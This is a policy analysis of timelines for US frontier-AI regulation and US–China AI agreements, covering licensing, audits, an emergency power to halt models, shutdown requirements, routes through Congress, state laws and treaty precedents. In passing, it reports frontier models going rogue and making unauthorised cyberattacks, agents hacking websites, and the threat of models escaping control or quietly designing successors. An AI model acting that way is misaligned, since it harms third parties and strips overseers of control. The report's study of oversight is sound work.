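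The verifiers would also arrive late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first verifier that day, the biggest developers would have until the end of June 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not come until that December. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, a superhuman AI researcher could have been at work for a year by then.

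On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. Its best-known change would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which reported on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe two changes that matter more here: developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and they would face disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

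Audits have a major political advantage over licences, which lack the joint support of large developers and safety advocates. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference that both groups already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's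 or user's control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending.

If a licensed verifier concluded that a model had reached this point, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two stages in which the Secretary could then act. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful disobedience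 would be a crime.

This is a much better tool than the export letter that took Fable 5 offline. The Secretary has to give reasons, name the conditions for lifting the order and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The order also covers internal use and any new model the company makes by modifying the old one. The Secretary apparently wouldn't have to wait for the rules on frameworks and verifiers, so this part of the bill could work within days of becoming law.

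The power has two limits that should worry people with short timelines. First, it would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders, but it leaves officials with no other power to use if a court blocks this one. Second, the definition fits a sudden disaster better than a gradual loss of control. If a model is quietly designing its successor, an official might be unable to say which incident will kill 50 people, or when, until it is too late to act.

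Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Anthropic has been the target of two executive orders this year, so it has reason to prefer a judge, and its concern about political abuse is fair. In an emergency, a judge can act within a day or two, but has to understand highly technical evidence in that time. Letting the Commerce Secretary halt the model first, with a hearing soon after, seems better when a delay of hours might matter.

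An emergency order to shut down an AI system works only if the company can carry it out. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to do so, according to Crowell & Moring. Anthropic could already shut down models on servers it controlled in June. This is harder if a model is running in many customers' data centres, and probably impossible if someone has copied the weights. Under the bill, companies would have to prepare for a shutdown in advance, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order one only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents.

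### A ban until something changes

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than licensing. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and it would bar the release of superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. The scope of the ban depends on how many of these criteria a system must meet. If METR is right about Anthropic, current models already accelerate AI research, so a version of the Act that required only one criterion would ban products people use today.

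The condition for ending the pause is also odd, because creating an agency doesn't make a model any safer. Congress could end the pause by setting up an agency with an office and a director but no examiners, or let it run for years by failing to fund the agency. It would make more sense to end the pause for each model once the agency had approved it, which would turn the ban into a licensing system with a strict starting point. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act may come closer to that. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal safeguards was in place, and employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.

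A ban's one advantage when time is short is that it can take effect before a regulator is ready. A licensing system without examiners either blocks or approves everything.

### How long a competent regulator takes to build

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules for frameworks and verifiers, license the verifiers, receive the incident reports and read the unredacted versions of what companies publish. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, complains that the bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special hiring powers, and lets it charge only narrow fees, even though the main rules are due in 180 days.

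The bill's sponsors had a better plan in their June draft. It would have given the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that tests AI models, and authorised $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only by agreement. The LessWrong post calls it under-resourced and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

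Britain's AI Security Institute is a better guide to how fast a government can build this capacity. The government announced £100 million for its predecessor in April 2023, and the institute published its first test results on leading models 13 months later, in May 2024. By 2025 it listed more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It did this by hiring quickly and paying well. It did not have to write any binding rules, and it still has no power to refuse a model a licence.

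Licensing would not need many examiners. If six developers each submit four models a year, and each model takes ten examiners six weeks, the work comes to 1,440 person-weeks a year, or about 32 full-time people. It would be hard to find 32 people who can spot what a leading laboratory has missed, when the same laboratories want to hire them. Reviews may also take longer than six weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven, even though it did not have to end in a yes or no.

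Examiners also need a secure place to work. A government that collected the weights of every frontier model in one building would create an obvious target for spies. Inspecting each model at its developer's premises avoids this and saves the year or more it might take to build a secure data centre. Examiners then have to check that the company is showing them the real system.

Licensing can be slow when a regulator has to review an unfamiliar design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted NuScale's application for a small modular reactor in March 2017 and finished its safety review 41 months later, in August 2020. The rule certifying the design took effect in February 2023. The commission had decades of experience and detailed standards, which no AI regulator has. An AI model reviewed at that pace would be several generations out of date by the end of the review.

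A well-funded regulator with special hiring powers could probably issue rough, provisional licences about a year after a law passed by borrowing staff and tests from existing institutes. It would need two or three years before it could examine a safety case independently. The office in the July bill would take longer because it would have to secure funding first.

### Whether licensing is worth it

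The case for licensing is that somebody outside the company examines a dangerous model before it does harm, whereas audits and reports tend to come afterwards. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026. A single quarterly report on internal use might have covered all three, by which time the company might have been using the first for months to develop its successors. A licence for internal use would have made the company wait before starting that work.

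The most serious difficulty is that there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives through better medicine but might cause a disaster that kills a million people. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which is an expected loss of 10,000. No test can reliably tell those two chances apart in a 45-day review.

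A regulator can still base licences on things it can check, such as whether outsiders can steal the weights, whether the shutdown switch works, and whether the model helps a novice make a weapon. It can also refuse whole categories of use, as Heron's examiners did with research on its successor. Licensing on these terms would catch careless companies but couldn't prove that a model was safe. Officials should say so, or the public will read a licence as a guarantee.

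Licensing can also protect the leading companies, because they can afford the lawyers and tests. Anderljung and Korinek accept that the market may become more concentrated, and propose subsidies for smaller developers and stronger antitrust enforcement. A high compute threshold also exempts most newcomers. But the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, training a dangerous model could take fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill would then exempt companies it ought to cover.

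Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Examiners may hope for jobs at the laboratories, and under the FRONTIER Act developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The bill has some protections. Verifiers would have to show independence from the industry and could lose their licences if models they passed turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's auditors would report on the market every year. But the bill would also make verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes a reason to be careful. If the regulator assigned the verifiers and paid them from a levy on developers, developers could not choose lenient ones.

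Delay also means that people get medicines and software later. In Heron's case the regulator delayed the release by 105 days, but people could still use older models, so they lost only the new model's advantages over them. That loss is tolerable if there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within two years. It's harder to justify for someone who expects AGI in 2050, which is a good reason to let the licensing law expire unless Congress renews it.

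The same delay could help foreign rivals. A delay of 105 days is about half of the seven-month lead over China that Epoch AI estimated. Release delays don't accumulate across models if the developer starts training each new model on time. Delays to internal use can accumulate, because if a model could have helped to build its successor, work on the successor starts later. Restricting internal use therefore does the most for safety but also erodes the lead the most, unless rivals accept a similar restriction. A licence can partly make up for this by requiring security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, since theft of the best model would erase the lead.

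## Getting a law passed in time

A licensing system for frontier models would need an act of Congress, and a cap on training runs almost certainly would too. Congress can move quickly. In 2020 it passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring an emergency. Members have also introduced several general bills on the safety of frontier models, but Congress has not passed one. How long a bill takes depends largely on its route through Congress and on whether the president wants it.

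### The ordinary route

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, a session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. In the House, the majority party's leaders then choose whether to schedule a vote, and a simple majority can pass the bill. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

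Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill it hasn't passed by the end of its term dies. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act or the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the committees will have to start over.

Several bipartisan AI safety bills had stalled by mid-September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described where the leaders stood. The industry had just issued dire warnings about its own models. Speaker Mike Johnson responded that the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but his deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI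 regulation in depth at a policy lunch that month.

### How the chip bills reached the defence bill

A must-pass bill can get a measure past many of these obstacles. The best-known example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. A measure attached to it doesn't need a separate vote in either chamber, and a president can block the measure only by vetoing the whole bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in this year's bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him nine days later.

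The three chip bills took this route.

| Bill | Introduction in the House | Committee approval | Agreement to attach it | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | 15 May 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 18½ months |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 18 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 11½ months |
| MATCH Act | 2 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 8 months |

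The Chip Security Act waited ten months in committee, even though it would require only $12 million of spending up to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved it a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

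The AI OVERWATCH Act cleared the same committee in only 34 days, by 42 votes to 2 (Lawfare). Having a precedent to copy helped the sponsors. Congress has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026), and the bill applies the same kind of review to chips.

The defence bill also had problems. On 14 July Senator Jim Banks announced that he had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The same day, Senate Democrats blocked debate on that version, partly over Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, had no comparable chip restrictions. The two chambers would therefore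 have to settle the matter when they negotiated the final text. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed at that stage.

The Nvidia scandal began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence regarded Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, as a Chinese asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Lau and colleagues' timeline, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Jensen Huang maintains that he never believed she was a spy.

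The scandal pushed the people who controlled the defence bill toward new restrictions. Johnson now saw a growing consensus for them, and Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times. Republicans also had a reason to hurry, because Democrats would control both chambers from January. The last person whose consent they needed was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland reports that he gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. That was five weeks after the first report about Alice Huang.

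Congress could act in five weeks because the bills had already been through committee and had sponsors in both parties. Without those bills, Congress might only have held hearings about the scandal. The bills also largely matched President Trump's stated policy, since he had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

The measures have not become law. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final defence package, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Last year the Senate passed the defence bill on 17 December (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Votes to Pass the FY 2026 NDAA*, 2025). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The odds look better now that Scott has agreed.

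A mistake attached to a defence bill can also stay in law for a long time. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman who voted for the 1998 defence bill, describes how that bill put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US rules. Congress did not let the president relax the rules until the defence bill he signed in January 2013, more than 14 years later. The article argues that the chip bills will help Huawei in the same way. Whether or not that is right, an expiry date is a simple precaution, and the 18-month limit that Eastland reports for the chip ban is sensible.

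An AI safety bill could use the same route in 2027, but its sponsors would have to persuade the chair of every committee with a claim to the subject, and a licensing system for American companies fits a defence bill less naturally than a ban on selling chips to China does. The defence bill also normally passes in December, so someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would need to use a bill that passes sooner, such as one to fund the government.

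### Emergency legislation

Congress has moved much faster after a shock.

| Statute | Triggering event | Signature | Days | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Surveillance proposals that officials had sought for years |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (the bank rescue) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 | A Treasury rescue plan from that spring |
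| CARES Act | National emergency declaration, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 | Unemployment insurance, small-business loans and the Federal Reserve's lending powers |

These figures depend on where the count begins. The CARES Act came 67 days after the first confirmed US case of COVID-19, and the bank rescue came more than six months after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed. In both cases Congress had warning but waited until the damage was obvious.

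All three laws relied on officials' earlier work, and existing agencies could start carrying them out at once. The sitting president also wanted each of them. They mostly gave the executive more power or more money to hand out, and none mainly restricted a powerful American industry. Even with President Bush's support, the House rejected the first version of the bank rescue on 29 September 2008. It passed a revised one four days later, after share prices had plunged.

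Passing the Patriot Act so quickly caused problems that took years to become clear. In October 2001 a House committee unanimously approved an anti-terrorism bill with limits on the new surveillance powers, but the House leadership replaced it with a broader text just before the vote. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused its power, expanded by the Act, to demand records without a court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorised the government's mass collection of telephone records. Congress had set some of the powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it kept renewing most of them.

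The bank rescue had better results. The Treasury's first proposal was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight but kept the wording broad, so within two weeks of the law's signing the Treasury could switch from buying bad mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. Taxpayers eventually lost about $31 billion, a small part of the $700 billion Congress had authorised. The speed of the CARES Act made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

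The nearest thing to a ready emergency statute for frontier AI is the part of the FRONTIER Act that would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model. Congress could pass it separately, with an expiry date and the right to a quick hearing, but it might take a catastrophe before Congress acts. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), frontier models have already gone rogue and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and no emergency law has followed. Emergency legislation is a good way to respond to a disaster that people survive and understand, but a poor plan against a loss of control that nobody notices for 18 days.

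### The states, the EU and China

A state can act without waiting for Washington. California matters most because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there.

| Measure | Introduction or first draft | Signature or final text | First binding duty | Time to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
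| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | Registration from November 2026; main duties from 1 January 2027 | 20 months |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | 17 May 2024 | None before the state replaced it | – |
| Utah HB 286 | Early 2026 | None | None | – |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 (bans on certain uses) | 45 months |
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
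| China's labelling rules for AI content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Just under 12 months |

California's 12 months don't include an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed exactly a year before he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. The veto set supporters back a year, and the law they got is weaker, mainly requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

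Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act, which covers uses such as hiring and lending, about a month after the bill was introduced. It then postponed the start date, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. By then xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A long compliance period lets developers prepare, but it also gives opponents time to get the law changed.

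Utah's bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would have required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable". The bill still cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

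The EU took longest. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added most of them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Some developers changed their behaviour sooner, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025. A government that starts a comparable law now is unlikely to enforce it before the 2030s unless it borrows much of the EU's text.

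China is quicker because its agencies can issue binding rules without a legislative vote. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. Companies still got some important changes. The draft would have made them guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final text they must take steps to improve its accuracy. The measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public, so they don't cover purely internal use.

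American agencies can act this quickly when Congress has already given them the power. The November rule on chip rentals took effect three days after the Commerce Department filed it. So when time is short, the most useful thing a legislature can do may be to give an agency a power with clear limits and let it work out the technical details.

### The dispute over preemption

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. The technology industry has sought preemption of state AI laws since at least 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried to revive the idea in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order that cut off some federal broadband money to states with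 "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can't do that by itself, but lawsuits and threats to funding can still discourage state legislators, and in Utah a letter helped stop a bill.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, for three years, new state duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and set terms for their own purchases. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum and preempt only weaker state laws.

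Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard for AI. He warns in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses will bear the heaviest costs. He cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the information they may keep to do so. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI.

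Fiefia answers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing an earlier draft that included a three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down. But Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are most of what the FRONTIER Act covers.

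The industry's case for preemption is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because only a handful of state laws regulate frontier developers and those companies can afford lawyers in every state. With short timelines, the danger of preemption is a gap in the rules. If the FRONTIER Act passed in January 2027 and blocked new state duties at once, states could not respond to a new danger while the Commerce Department was still writing its rules. Congress could avoid this gap by starting preemption only when the matching federal duty applies. It could also set a federal floor, which lets states be more protective, but judges may then have to decide which state laws qualify, and companies would have to wait for the answer.

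### A Democratic Congress and a president opposed to regulation

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they can schedule votes and call witnesses, but they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they will need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Changing the Senate's rules on debate would remove the need for Republican votes to end debate, but not to override a veto.

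Committee chairs may also slow things down. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee and Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint one with the House, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Van Hollen would leave urgent bills with the existing committees. That seems better when time is short, because a new committee needs members, staff and an agreed remit before it can write anything.

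Democrats who propose slowing AI down have some support from voters. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some Republicans have also backed such proposals. But Trump's view matters more than a few Republican votes, because overriding his veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber of Congress.

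Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their bills with the framework the White House sent Congress in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. Trump might sign a bill limited to those aims, but it would do almost nothing about a dangerous frontier model.

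Preemption is probably the most valuable thing Democrats can offer him, because the same framework calls for a single national standard with minimal burdens. They could accept a temporary limit on state laws about frontier models in return for mandatory audits, reports on internal use and an emergency power. Democrats would lose much of that bargaining power with Trahan's floor, though it may be the only version her party will support. If the two sides reached a deal by the summer, it could become law as part of the defence bill in December 2027, and the first audits would probably follow in 2028.

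## Reaching an international agreement

A law that Congress passes does not bind a developer in Shanghai, so a lasting limit on American companies would need a matching promise from China, and eventually from anyone else who could afford enough chips. Governments can make some kinds of promise within days, but they usually take years to agree to give up something they badly want.

### Five forms, from a hotline to a treaty

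| Form | Who can conclude it for the United States | Binding force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Any official with the president's authority | Little beyond keeping the line open | One side stops answering |
| Joint statement | The president or a cabinet member | None in law | Either side ignores it |
| Political commitment | The president or a cabinet member, often alongside other governments | None in law, though it names specific conduct | A government resumes what it had stopped |
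| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with the approval of Congress | International law | Notice, which a later president can give |
| Ratified treaty | The president, once two-thirds of voting senators consent | International law, and in part US law | Notice, usually of three to six months |

Xi Jinping faces fewer obstacles in China, where the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and does not defy the party leadership.

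A communication channel between governments is easy to agree on because neither side gives anything up, but it only works if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

Political commitments can change behaviour quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither government could inspect the other's withdrawals, but both already wanted these weapons out of the field. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had also stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed them on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would.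 A voluntary pause in frontier AI training could end just as suddenly, and outsiders might not notice.

An executive agreement does not need the Senate's consent, but the president would still need a statute authorizing him to stop an American company's training run at home. A 1961 law also bars the executive branch from agreeing to limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Opponents of an AI limit would surely argue that this law covers frontier models.

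From January, a treaty would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators, assuming every senator voted and all the Democrats supported it. Congress may also have to pass a law before a ratified treaty applies to American companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass such a law for it until October 1998.

### How long earlier agreements took

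The US–Soviet hotline let the two countries' leaders exchange written messages quickly. The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapon.

| Agreement | Earlier talks | Negotiation of the text | Signature | Entry into force |
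|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 4 months, from December 1962 | 2½ months | 20 June 1963 | The same day; the line opened on 30 August |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nearly 5 years, from October 1958 | 15–25 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly 5 years, from January 1982 | 9½ months | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
| New START | A few weeks, from April 2009 | 11 months | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 |
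| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years, from 1968 | About 12 years | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |

Fear helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree quickly to set up a hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both governments could see that such a delay might lead to nuclear war. Agreement was also easier because the hotline was cheap, gave neither side an advantage and didn't need a Senate vote.

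The July 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban took less than two weeks because the negotiators left out underground tests. The two sides had argued for years about how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union to check for them. The Americans had come down to seven a year, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the country, so a ban on those needed no inspections. Only three governments were negotiating, and their leaders wanted a result that month.

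Reaching agreement that quickly meant accepting a much weaker treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades.

It helped the Montreal Protocol's negotiators that a small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and that the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. Parties also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The parties can tighten the agreed cuts without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement with a compute threshold would need a similar provision so that the threshold could be lowered as algorithms improve.

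New START took almost 21 months from the first round of talks to entry into force, even though the negotiators had an earlier treaty to copy, decades of practice and two presidents who wanted a deal. If American and Chinese negotiators started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, their treaty would take effect in the autumn of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then, in 2027. But the test ban took only 87 days from the start of the final negotiation to entry into force, so a government that has already settled the hard questions could still bring a treaty into force in time.

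Negotiations sometimes produce no agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which did not have a bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

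Baruch asked the country that was behind to stop where it was and trust the country that was ahead. An AI agreement that froze the American lead would require the same of China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry called it the first such dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. The dialogue was part of the two countries' trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade officials can meet often and have things to bargain with. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks may end too, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

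On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. A day later, China's State Council confirmed nearly the same text but called the subject AI rather than super intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both versions. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

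The US and Chinese governments left most of the practical details open, including what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, reports that someone on the Chinese side of the talks blamed a shortage of time. It lists what the governments still had to settle: which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how soon a country must report it, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not report.

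These details determine whether the channel would help in an emergency. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power company's network, American officials would need to tell Beijing which system did it, when the company switched it off and what it had accessed or changed. But they would first have to learn this from the company, and even the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report, so Beijing might wait three days for an explanation, even with a hotline.

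Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

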